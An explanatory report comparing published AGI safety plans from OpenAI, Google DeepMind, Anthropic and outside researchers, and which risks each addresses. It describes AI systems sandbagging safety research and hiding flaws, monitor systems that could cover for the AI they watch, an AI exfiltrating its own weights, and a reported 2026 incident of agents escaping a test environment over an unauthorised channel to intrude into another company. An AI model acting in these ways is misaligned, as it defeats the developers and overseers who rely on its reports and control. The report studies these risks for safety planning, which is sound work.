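# Which risks AI developers' and independent researchers' AGI plans address

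## The plans, the kinds of risk, and what counts as planning for one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. The companies that hope to build it, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Google's AI research arm) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have published plans for the period when it arrives. So have researchers outside those companies. Their worries differ. Some fear criminals who would use the AI. Others fear an AI that acts against its makers' intentions, a shock to jobs and institutions, or the few people who would control the AI.

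### What the plans are for

Definitions of AGI differ. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*, a news report on a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026, defines AGI as AI that can perform most of the cognitive tasks people can. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A company could therefore announce AGI in NDTV's sense with a system that falls well short of DeepMind's definition. Some authors prefer the term transformative AI, which means AI able to replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research.

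AI research matters more here than other remote jobs because once AI systems can do it, they can help build better AI systems, which then do the research faster still. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that this feedback loop will occur, and also plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030. If both happen, people will have very little time to notice a problem and respond.

Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) gives dates for the same idea. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. His median guess at the start of 2025 was that an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and that a year later companies would have between ten thousand and a million automated researchers. He argues that anyone who gives these dates more than about a 10% chance should want a plan. He imagines an AI company that expects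 AGI by 2027 and offers to carry out any plan he gives it, provided the plan delays the company by no more than three months, and he wants to have the best possible answer ready.

For most technologies, it is sensible to release in stages, watch what goes wrong, and fix it. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind call this "observe and mitigate" and endorse it for most risks. It fails for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because even one would be unacceptable. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. But early planning relies on thin evidence, and premature rules can do more harm than good. The researchers therefore prepare now for risks when they can already foresee how they would arise, and defer more speculative ones, such as those peculiar to superintelligence.

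That middle course rests on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity: AI ability won't leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into it. OpenAI holds a similar view but draws a different lesson from it. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once pictured AGI as a sudden jump and now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress jumped, developers could only practise for the moment AGI arrives, but if it is gradual, they can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one, a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Gradual progress can still be fast, because the continuity that Shah and colleagues assume is relative to computing power and research effort, not time. A company could therefore be right about continuity and still run out of time, so Shah and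 colleagues plan for a period in which everything speeds up.

### Who writes them

In a vision statement, a company's leaders describe the future they want. *Built for broad benefit*, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), opens with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s and the way ordinary life changed as access spread. OpenAI's public policy agenda from the same month lists principles such as "universal prosperity" and "resilience" (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders can learn a good deal from such texts about what a company values, but the texts seldom contain much that outsiders can check.

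Safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, give outsiders more to check. In Google DeepMind's version, as Shah and colleagues describe it, staff test whether a model can help someone cause severe harm. They compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the policy calls for more protection. If the model reaches the threshold, they tighten security and restrict what users can get out of the model. OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework. These are still the companies' own rules, and OpenAI's framework includes revision as a principle. Shah and colleagues call their paper a research agenda, so it explains how DeepMind thinks without committing the company to rules.

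Company employees also publish checklists, in a personal capacity, of what their employer would need to get right. These employees know the work from the inside, but their checklists don't commit the company to anything. Independent checklists, such as Hobbhahn's, come from people outside the developers who try to say what any AI company should do at a minimum.

Reports on power concentration instead start with a threat and examine who could carry it out. *AI-enabled coups*, for example, concerns the possibility that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power.

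### Five risks in one company

Suppose a company builds an AI that can do the work of its own AI researchers. It runs thousands of copies day and night in its own data centres and, at first, doesn't release the system to the public. This is called internal deployment. Things could go wrong in five different ways.

Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using an AI system for it. For example, a criminal gang might steal a copy of the research AI and use it to attack a power grid. Companies disagree about what counts as misuse. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind count harm that a user causes "against the intent of the developer". OpenAI counts any use that violates laws and democratic values, and its examples include censorship and surveillance. If a company's chief executive ordered its AI to spy on journalists, that would be misuse under OpenAI's definition but not under a literal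 reading of DeepMind's, because the developer would intend the harm.

Misalignment is an AI system acting against the intentions or values of the people who build or use it. In the example, the research AI has picked up an aim of its own during training. It hides some of the flaws it finds when staff ask it to check its successor, or it deliberately does poor work on safety experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. Researchers at Anthropic write on the company's alignment blog that people who can't be sure of such a system will at best lose the use of their best tools, and at worst trust them anyway and fail to notice the sabotage.

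Shah and colleagues add the condition that the AI must *knowingly* cause the harm. They interpret "knowingly" broadly, to include anything already present in the system or its training, even biases the AI couldn't put into words. If an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, they classify that separately, as a mistake. OpenAI doesn't make this distinction, and its definition of misalignment includes actions on a user's behalf that have unintended bad consequences.

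Societal disruption is harm from rapid change itself, with no single wrongdoer. For example, the company starts to sell its research AI, which works as promised and which nobody abuses. Within a year, laboratories, consultancies and software firms need only a fraction of their staff, and schools and tax systems can't adjust that fast. Google DeepMind's nearest category is structural risk, which covers harm from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. This category is wider than societal disruption because it also includes people gradually handing over more political and economic decisions to AI.

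Power concentration means that a small group gains lasting control over decisions that others used to share or check. Before the research AI, the company's leaders needed hundreds of researchers, any of whom could object, resign or call a reporter. Now they need very few. In their discussion of misuse, Shah and colleagues note that a bad actor depends less on help from other people as automation spreads. If the leaders also keep the strongest system for themselves, they may build up a lead that puts them beyond the control of any court or parliament. All of this can happen even if the AI works properly and does what its owners tell it.

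The last of the five is unequal sharing of benefits, in which the gains from AI go mostly to a few people or countries. The research AI finds new drugs and materials, and shareholders and customers in rich countries collect nearly all of the value. The gains could be enormous. Shah and colleagues cite a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which AGI raises living standards worldwide to a level that is respectable in a developed country, increasing GDP tenfold. That scenario assumes that the gains reach everyone, which their size does not guarantee.

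Unequal sharing overlaps with other risks on the list, and OpenAI counts growing inequality as part of societal disruption. It deserves its own place because it can last long after the disruption has settled. It also differs from power concentration, since a government could tax an AI company heavily and send every household a cheque while five executives still decided what the AI does. OpenAI's policy agenda treats the two separately, with one principle about not consolidating power in the hands of the few and another about prosperity for everyone.

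Real events would mix these risks. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One commenter on the online post about *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a human coup could give misaligned systems an opportunity, because anyone who tries to take power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. The categories are still useful because the remedies differ. Better security around the model would stop the gang in the example but not the chief executive, who already has access.

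### Five ways to treat a risk

A risk can appear in a plan and still get no attention beyond the mention. Planners have roughly five options:

1. They prescribe action. Shah and colleagues want developers to test models for dangerous abilities and to restrict access to any model that has them.
2. They name the risk and propose nothing. Shah and colleagues mention growing inequality as a strain on democracy, then leave remedies to future work.
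3. They assign it to someone else. OpenAI expects societies to find democratic ways of deciding on the trade-offs that disruption brings.
4. They assume it away. Hobbhahn lists among his assumptions that the leaders of AI companies are trustworthy enough to use the first such AI for safety research.
5. They omit it. Hobbhahn writes nothing about who should receive the gains from AI.

The scale rates a plan on one risk at a time, so a single plan can receive all five marks across different risks. It measures the attention a plan gives to a risk, not the quality of its response. A prescribed remedy may be weak, and handing a problem to someone else may be the right choice. Shah and colleagues note that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI company cannot create by itself. Handing over a problem helps only if someone else takes it on.

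Some cases are borderline. To count as prescribing action, a plan has to make clear who should do what. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" through access to AI for everyone and democratic processes for key decisions. The promise of access counts as prescribing action because OpenAI can provide access and outsiders can see whether it does. The promise of democratic processes counts only as naming the risk until someone specifies the process and the decisions it governs.

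Assuming a risk away differs from omitting it, because a stated assumption gives readers something to dispute and makes it much easier to see what the plan leaves out. Hobbhahn states that he expects no major international treaties and no big legislation in the United States or Britain. A commenter who found this assumption reasonable still pointed out that the plan therefore leaves out work that could make the US government more likely to step in, or more likely to do something useful if it did.

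The scale doesn't measure how much an author cares about a risk. Hobbhahn wants as many of his assumptions as possible to hold, and he deliberately describes only the most minimal version of a plan. He compares this to asking whether a car could at least have brakes before considering airbags or seatbelts. Shah and colleagues limit themselves to severe harms but grant that other risks matter too, and they call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work in their paper. Similarly, a focus on coups doesn't mean that an author cares less about AI takeover. The post that introduces *AI-enabled coups* rates the two dangers as comparable in importance, and argues that such coups deserve study partly because they are much more neglected.

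The significance of an omission depends on who wrote the plan. A single researcher writing a blog post can reasonably leave out most subjects. A company can publish as many documents as it likes, so a subject missing from its safety framework may be covered in its vision statement. If neither document covers the subject, the omission is much harder to explain by limited scope.

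## OpenAI's plan: shared benefits, misuse prevention and societal adaptation

OpenAI has revised its list of risks several times since 2018, adding some, renaming others and no longer mentioning a few. By the end of 2026, it was proposing limits on the technology it had set out to build.

### From the Charter to the 2025 statement

OpenAI's first list of AGI risks, in its 2018 Charter, was short. The company promised not to enable uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It gave the most detail on the danger of a race in which companies close to AGI would have no time for safety precautions. To avoid this, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In Astral Codex Ten's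 *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander called this a great start and asked who would judge the odds and who would decide which rivals counted as safety-conscious.

Five years later, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) covered a longer list of risks, including misuse, "drastic accidents" and societal disruption. OpenAI noted that some people in the field consider the risks of AGI fictitious, but said it would operate as if they were existential. It would "significantly change" its plans to release successive models if releases began to help malicious actors, upset the economy or speed up an unsafe race. It wanted independent audits before new releases, and thought the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for training.

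In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI kept three categories but renamed accidents "misaligned AI". The new name is broader because it covers not only malfunctions but also AI that influences people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, or that undermines human control. "Human misuse" includes phishing, scams and personalised propaganda as well as censorship and surveillance. "Societal disruption" includes inequality, social tension and shifts in a society's dominant values.

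OpenAI no longer used the word "existential" and wrote instead of risks ranging from harm to one person up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It also dropped the idea of limiting the growth of training compute. It now relied on its Preparedness Framework for hard trade-offs.

### Five principles and three goals

In April 2026 Altman set out OpenAI's position again in *Our principles*, this time as five commitments:

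1. **Democratization.** OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power, through access for everyone and through democratic decisions that AI labs don't make alone.
2. **Empowerment.** Users get wide latitude to pursue their own goals. Where the effects are uncertain, OpenAI starts cautiously and relaxes its rules as evidence comes in.
3. **Universal prosperity.** OpenAI wants cheap AI in everyone's hands, and thinks governments may need new economic models so that everyone shares in the value.
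4. **Resilience.** OpenAI will work with governments and other companies to defend society against the new risks that AI brings.
5. **Adaptability.** OpenAI will change its positions as it learns, and will say when and why.

The first three principles are mostly about who gets AI and what they can do with it. None is devoted to misaligned AI. Altman mentions technical alignment under resilience, as work that OpenAI must also continue. He does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival, but he does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, because the Charter's promise had a specific trigger and action and the new one has neither.

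The last principle explains how OpenAI might compromise on the others. Altman is confident that prosperity will remain important, but he can imagine periods when OpenAI has to trade some empowerment for more resilience. That could mean restricting what users may do with a model until society has better defences.

Two months later Altman and Pachocki announced a "third phase" for the company. In the first phase OpenAI did research, and in the second it became a product company. Now it wants to make advanced AI abundant and affordable. Its three goals are to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, to accelerate the economy while making sure that people share widely in the gains, and to build an automated AI researcher. This researcher would take over more and more of the research process while people can still steer it. Altman and Pachocki believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a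 significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff.

Of OpenAI's goals, building an automated researcher has the most bearing on misalignment, and it could reduce or increase the risk. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is a hard research problem and that people won't make progress fast enough without AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes. But the automated researcher would also speed up the development of stronger AI. They acknowledge this and want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work falls behind. OpenAI can build the researcher by itself, but the organisation depends on governments and rivals that have not agreed to it.

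### Why OpenAI releases as it goes

OpenAI favours iterative deployment because it expects gradual progress, which would let it learn from low-stakes mistakes with today's model before releasing the next. Releasing a system shows its developer how real users abuse or misunderstand it, which laboratory tests can only roughly predict. It also gives lawmakers and employers time to react to something they have seen for themselves. In 2023, OpenAI most wanted to avoid a "one shot to get it right" scenario. It could still restrict a riskier system to trusted users, or publish a tool that the AI has made while keeping the AI itself in-house.

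In 2023 OpenAI argued that the potential gains from AGI were too large for society to want to stop it forever. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with electricity. By their account, average lifespan rose by about 23 years and average income by about half by the end of the twentieth century, and electrification and related technologies enabled many of the advances behind this. If AI brings similar gains, people will die while waiting for them. This is a strong argument against giving up AGI permanently, but a much weaker one against taking a few more years, because a delay would only postpone most of the benefits.

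Careful releases also can't protect anyone from another company's model. Even if OpenAI trains its system to refuse every question about making a virus, an attacker could use a different one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that he expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's best and become broadly available. So society needs defences that work whichever model the attacker has, which is what OpenAI means by resilience.

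Altman's first example is a new pathogen. He wants "pathogen-agnostic" countermeasures, which work against any germ, as cleaner indoor air does, so nobody has to guess which one an attacker will make. OpenAI has also backed a California bill, AB 1864, that would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, so that someone who got a recipe from an AI would still have to pass screening to get the DNA.

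His other example is software, where an AI that finds security holes can help attackers exploit them or help defenders fix them first. Altman wants OpenAI to use its models quickly to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software, and to train them to help everyone write safer code. Speed matters because the defenders' advantage is temporary. Lehane cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", the limited time before powerful means of attack become widespread.

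Altman and Pachocki compare this to how societies adapted to cars with seatbelts, driving licences, crash tests and traffic laws, while people kept driving. It's a good comparison for misuse and for many kinds of disruption. But societies could learn from car crashes because each one left nearly everyone alive, and that may not be true of the worst AI risks.

Alexander pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning supports a slower schedule than OpenAI's own. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one model, wait until people and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, when it was already preparing to release GPT-4.

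Alexander guessed at better reasons for the hurry. One is that researchers learn more about safety from advanced models than from weak ones, so a careful company with a two-year lead should keep it for now and use it for safety work just before dangerous systems arrive. Another is that fast progress today uses up the easy improvements in algorithms, so later progress would have to wait for bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. He doubted that any of this would work. Rivals had matched OpenAI's advances within months, so there was no lasting lead to use, and the plan needed companies to become cautious when caution would hurt them most.

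### Sharing the gains

OpenAI's most detailed proposals are economic. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, is a set of "early and exploratory" ideas for governments preparing for superintelligence. OpenAI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them.

The document lists more risks than the 2025 statement. According to the passages in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), OpenAI warns of lost jobs and disrupted industries, misuse by bad actors, misaligned systems that evade human control, governments or institutions that use AI to undermine democratic values, and growing concentration of power and wealth. On concentration, it sees a risk that the economic gains will go to a small number of "firms like OpenAI", and that workers will become more productive without feeling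 better off.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of its plan, contains eleven ideas about the economy and nine about safety and institutions. The best known is a public wealth fund. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*, AI companies would put in the first money, the fund would invest it in long-term assets, and Americans would receive dividends even if they owned no shares. OpenAI also wants to shift taxes from wages towards capital and AI-driven gains, because governments pay for public programmes partly by taxing wages, and AI may shrink the share of income that people earn by working. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the taxes would include higher rates on capital gains for top earners.

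OpenAI also proposes help for workers during the transition. Cash payments, retraining and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption from AI passed a set level, so laid-off workers wouldn't have to wait for a new law. Health cover and pensions would follow people from job to job. Employers would turn productivity gains into better pay or shorter hours, and OpenAI suggests trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. For safety, it proposes audits of the few most capable models before and after release, plans for containing a dangerous AI that has escaped control, and legal limits on how governments use AI.

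Nearly all of this is work for governments, so by the scale in the previous section OpenAI mostly assigns the problem to someone else. It has little choice on taxes and pensions, but handing over safety work is harder to justify. *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, published by Tech Policy Press, complains that OpenAI is passing governments the research it used to do itself, citing its disbanded superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. It also objects that the wealth fund would in effect put every citizen into an AI mutual fund. Voters whose dividends depend on AI companies have a reason to oppose rules that would cut those companies' profits.

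Others questioned how new or sincere the ideas were. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), a former US Senate staffer said OpenAI deserved credit for putting them on paper, but that she had heard most of them in Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* notes that in 2024 OpenAI vigorously opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers submit safety plans and face liability for catastrophes. In September 2026 Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. He said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. A sceptic can still reply that a company gives up little by supporting a bill before it takes effect.

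### Whose power OpenAI worries about

OpenAI has worried about concentrated power since the Charter, but its idea of who might hold that power has changed a great deal.

| Date | Document | Who might hold too much power |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI, Charter | Nobody in particular |
| February 2023 | OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond* | An autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence |
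| 2025 | OpenAI, *How we think about safety and alignment* | Authoritarian regimes that use AGI better than democracies do |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, *Our principles* | "A small handful of companies" that control superintelligence |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | A few companies, governments or individuals |

In 2023 and 2025 the danger came from foreign governments, and the natural response was for a company in a democracy to stay ahead. By 2026 the danger included companies like OpenAI. That September, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman warned of two ways AI could go very badly: humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in a single person or company.

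OpenAI's main remedy for concentrated power is still to give everyone access, though people dispute whether access really disperses power. Lehane adds public standards and independent checks as a second remedy. He argues that frontier laboratories largely write their own rules at present, so these measures would take some power away from them. That argument is easier to test, because readers can check whether a law allows outsiders to overrule a company.

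### An ordinary tool, and errors that may be final

The most thorough criticism of OpenAI's framing came in response to the 2025 statement. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the document was very good given its assumptions, but he rejected those assumptions.

His main objection is that OpenAI treats AI as a "mere tool" that will keep doing what people direct it to do. He thinks that developers could in theory build AI this way, but that competition would soon undo it. If a company has a manager approve each decision its AI makes, then once those approvals add nothing, a rival without such a manager will be faster and cheaper, and the company will have to drop its manager too. As this happens across the economy, people gradually lose control, even though nobody has misused an AI and every AI has done as it was told.

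Mowshowitz grants that OpenAI's three categories are technically complete, since either a person does something bad, the AI does, or nobody does and the result is bad anyway. Gradual loss of control would have to fall under the third category, societal disruption. But OpenAI's examples there are inequality, social tension and the wrong governments pulling ahead, and in all of them OpenAI assumes that humans still run society. Mowshowitz calls this assumption "economic normal" and finds it odd in a document where OpenAI predicts a future more different from today than today is from the 1500s.

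In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki stated the goal of human direction more firmly, writing that automating everything would be dangerous and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. They also wrote that commercial and national competition is hard to escape, and Mowshowitz thinks the goal will fail for that reason.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written by one author who doesn't speak for the whole institute, criticizes the method of learning by trial. It first objects to the word "continuous". In forecasting, progress is continuous if it follows the trend that earlier data would have predicted, however fast that is. OpenAI expects centuries' worth of change to begin within a few years, and the response argues that being able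 to predict such a change doesn't make it manageable.

OpenAI says it can't work out safety from theory alone and must learn from real systems. The author argues that a decent chance of extinction is a reason to wait, and that being scientific doesn't require running an experiment that might kill everyone. OpenAI also believes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but admits that this is "not yet proven". The author points out that an AI able to solve alignment might also be able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are, or which comes first. If they are close together, OpenAI could pass the dangerous level while still looking for the useful one.

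OpenAI's statement did contain a partial answer to this, which is to stack several safeguards so that all of them would have to fail before something went badly wrong. How well this works depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that training has produced a misaligned model and that each of four further checks would miss it one time in ten. If the checks are independent, all four miss it once in ten thousand cases. But Mowshowitz expects that a model clever enough to get past one check will mostly get past the others too, and he would count all four as at most one extra chance to catch it. On that view, all four would miss it at least one time in ten.

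Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, provided a developer uses it to find out when to stop. He disagrees with Altman about GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first held back for fear of malicious use. Altman calls that worry misplaced in hindsight, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. Mowshowitz thinks holding the model back was sensible, since OpenAI could test whether it was harmful while it could still switch it off.

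### Limits on superintelligence

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and some 700 took part in the intrusion. OpenAI survived this serious error, learned from it and tightened its controls, consistent with its philosophy. But the victim was another company, and releasing models in stages would not have prevented the intrusion because the agents got out during testing.

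The tone of OpenAI's statements then changed. In September, Lehane wrote that the company shouldn't pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, until it can do so safely. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. In November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed a way to measure how close developers are to such a point.

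Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next in a test set, so lower is better. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct text rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

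These small, steady steps fit OpenAI's belief in gradual progress. But Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and says that transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. Smooth progress on the measure that developers watch can therefore still bring sudden changes in what a model can do, which was Mowshowitz's third objection to the 2025 statement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomed the proposal and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

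Exame notes that the measure has gaps, because each laboratory tests on different data and improvements made after the main training run can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine the measure with others, and asks developers not to cross an agreed limit until they can monitor their models better. No agreement or rule is yet in force.

Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published the newest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026. They still think building smarter AI is imperative, but they now want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. They would also require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.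 They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

This brings OpenAI considerably closer to its critics. The MIRI author wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, and under the second proposal they would carry some of it. Mowshowitz had argued that people could lose control without any misalignment. OpenAI now agrees, but it fears a system too clever to understand, while he fears that ordinary competition could push people to hand over decisions to systems well below any limit. The limits also depend on rivals accepting them, and OpenAI complains that it already makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

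In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, but he has not said where that limit should be.

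## Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's choice of risks

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic put misaligned AI at the centre of their plans, whereas Altman's five principles for OpenAI focus on benefits and misuse. The two companies differ more over the risk that a developer's own leaders might use an obedient AI to take power.

### Who intends the harm

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to who, if anyone, intends harm. The user is the adversary in misuse, and the AI is the adversary in misalignment. Nobody intends harm when an AI makes a mistake.

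Structural risks have no adversary either. For example, dozens of power companies could hand control to AI agents because their competitors have done so, and the agents could react to one another in a way that causes a blackout. No single company or agent would be at fault.

Shah and colleagues chose this test because the remedies differ. A developer can block a hostile user's access to dangerous abilities, but a hostile AI already has them, so the developer has to train and supervise the AI better. As a result, the test splits some familiar dangers across categories. The first International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, treats loss of control as one kind of risk, but Shah and colleagues would divide it into three. A person who deliberately sets an AI loose is misusing it, an AI that escapes against its developer's wishes is misaligned, and a society that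 gradually lets AI make its decisions faces a structural risk.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic plan only for misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. This may be too optimistic, because people mostly make mistakes separately, whereas thousands of copies of one AI would share the same blind spot. Two precautions they list, staged release and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, would help if the companies that buy the AI also follow them.

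Google DeepMind calls structural risks "a much bigger category", but leaves them out because each one needs its own remedy, which a developer often can't supply. It expects some of its technical work to help indirectly. If developers learn to train a model towards any goal they choose, governments could require models to meet standards that are too vague to write as precise rules.

### Google DeepMind's defences against its own AI

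Shah and colleagues plan for only two risks, misalignment and misuse, and give misalignment much more space, about 38 pages against 14. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment.

The first is to train the AI to want what its developers want. This requires people to judge whether its answers are good, which becomes hard once the AI knows more than they do. Someone watching a Go program far stronger than any human may not know whether a strange move is brilliant or a blunder. So the researchers want AI systems to help with the judging, an approach they call amplified oversight. For example, two copies of a model could each point out flaws in the other's work to a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other has a reason to expose it. Developers would then train the AI on a wide range of situations, especially those in which it fails, because good behaviour in training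 may not carry over to new situations.

The second line of defence is designed for cases where the first has failed. Developers would treat the AI like an employee they don't trust, limiting what it can access and logging what it does. A monitor that uses little compute would read everything and pass suspicious cases to one that uses more. To test these safeguards, a team would deliberately push a model towards causing harm and see how far it got. However, the monitors are also AI systems, and a misaligned one might hide the misbehaviour of the system it is supposed to watch.

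Containing a misaligned AI also can't replace aligning it. Shah and colleagues expect that before anyone builds superintelligence, AI systems will do most safety research, with each generation helping to align the next. An aligned AI would try its best at this research, but a misaligned one that developers have only contained might sabotage it.

They set aside some forms of misalignment for later, including goal drift, in which an AI's goals change while it works because something it learns changes its understanding of the world. In 2025 they thought AI was still too poor at learning new things during a task for this to matter much. They pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI, and asked developers to keep watching for improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the first version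 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). By the researchers' own reasoning, this is a good time to reconsider goal drift, though solving puzzles doesn't prove that an AI's goals will drift.

### The missing adversary

A chief executive who used the company's AI to take power would not fit any of Shah and colleagues' four areas. It wouldn't be misuse, misalignment or a mistake, since the AI would be doing what its developer wanted. It wouldn't be structural either, because changing one person's behaviour would prevent it. This gap doesn't contradict their claims, since they say their areas don't cover every possible harm. But because they judge harms against the developer's intentions, harm from a developer with bad intentions is hard to place.

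Google DeepMind and Anthropic guard against their own staff to some extent. They want to limit how many people can access a model's weights on their own, and to have researchers work through interfaces that the company can secure. These measures would make it harder for an employee to steal the model. They would do little to stop the executives who control access from misusing it, and might leave those executives with fewer people to persuade.

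Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported him. Altman went further and committed OpenAI to letting in independent evaluators. According to NDTV Profit, Google was also among the companies that signed a voluntary White House accord that month on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei's call was largely about losing control of AI, so Hassabis's support fits the emphasis of the 2025 paper.

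### A checklist from inside Anthropic

Sam Bowman leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic. In *The Checklist* (2024), he lists what Anthropic or a similar developer would need to do for superhuman AI to go well. He published it with permission, but he writes that nothing in it is a firm commitment and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He also warns that the list leans towards technical research and catastrophic risks because of his job.

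He divides the work into three chapters according to how capable the company's best models are. In the first, they fall short of transformative AI. In the second, they reach it but aren't yet dramatically better than people in most fields. In the third, they are broadly superhuman. His 25 goals fall roughly into these groups:

| Risk | Chapter 1: before transformative AI | Chapter 2: transformative AI |
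|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Train early systems to be trustworthy; understand their inner workings | Find a way to align much smarter systems |
| Misuse and theft | Protect model weights from most attackers | Protect them from the most advanced states |
| Misalignment and misuse together | Eleven goals, including outside safeguards, safety tests, independent review and readiness to pause | Evaluate constantly; release dangerous systems with care |
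| Societal disruption | Help governments and others strengthen their defences | Offer tools for making important decisions well |
| Harm to AI systems themselves | Start a small programme on AI welfare | Make AI welfare a major priority |
| Falling behind competitors | Keep up in capabilities; protect research secrets; build adaptable research infrastructure | None |
| Power seized by the developer's leaders | None | None |

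Chapter 3 has no goals at all, for reasons explained below.

Misalignment accounts for much of the list, but Bowman sets two very different standards for it. In Chapter 1 the company can tolerate some risk, because it won't yet trust AI with the most important decisions and will probably catch bad behaviour before it becomes a global catastrophe. By the end of Chapter 2 the company must have solved alignment "fully, perfectly", or achieved something nearly as hard, such as an AI that reliably lets people correct it, because a misaligned system could by then quickly defeat the company's defences.

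He plans to get from the first standard to the second by having AI do most of the research, and he calls the second chapter "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". He warns that this chapter could end abruptly if AI starts to improve itself very fast. The company would then need a perfect solution and have very little time to find one.

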